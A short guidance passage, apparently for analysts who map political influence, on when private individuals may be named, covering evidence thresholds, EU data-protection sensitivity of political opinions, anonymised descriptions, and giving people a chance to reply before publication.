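Naming a person on weak evidence can harm them. A junior aide wrongly described as a company's ally could lose their job or receive threats, and would have far less chance than a minister of correcting the record. In the EU, data protection law also covers files on named people's political views, and it treats political opinions as especially sensitive.

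Ministers, senior officials, chief executives and registered lobbyists can expect to be named for what they do in those roles. A sensible minimum for naming anyone else is a document or two independent witnesses, and a good reason why readers need the name. Otherwise the published map can use a description such as "an adviser to the minister", as long as it doesn't identify the person. The analyst can keep the name in a restricted file, or not record it if it isn't needed. The analyst should leave out relatives and friends unless they took a deliberate part in the decision. Before publishing a private individual's name, the analyst should show that person the entry and allow time for a reply, unless doing so would expose a confidential source. In that case it is usually better to leave the name out.
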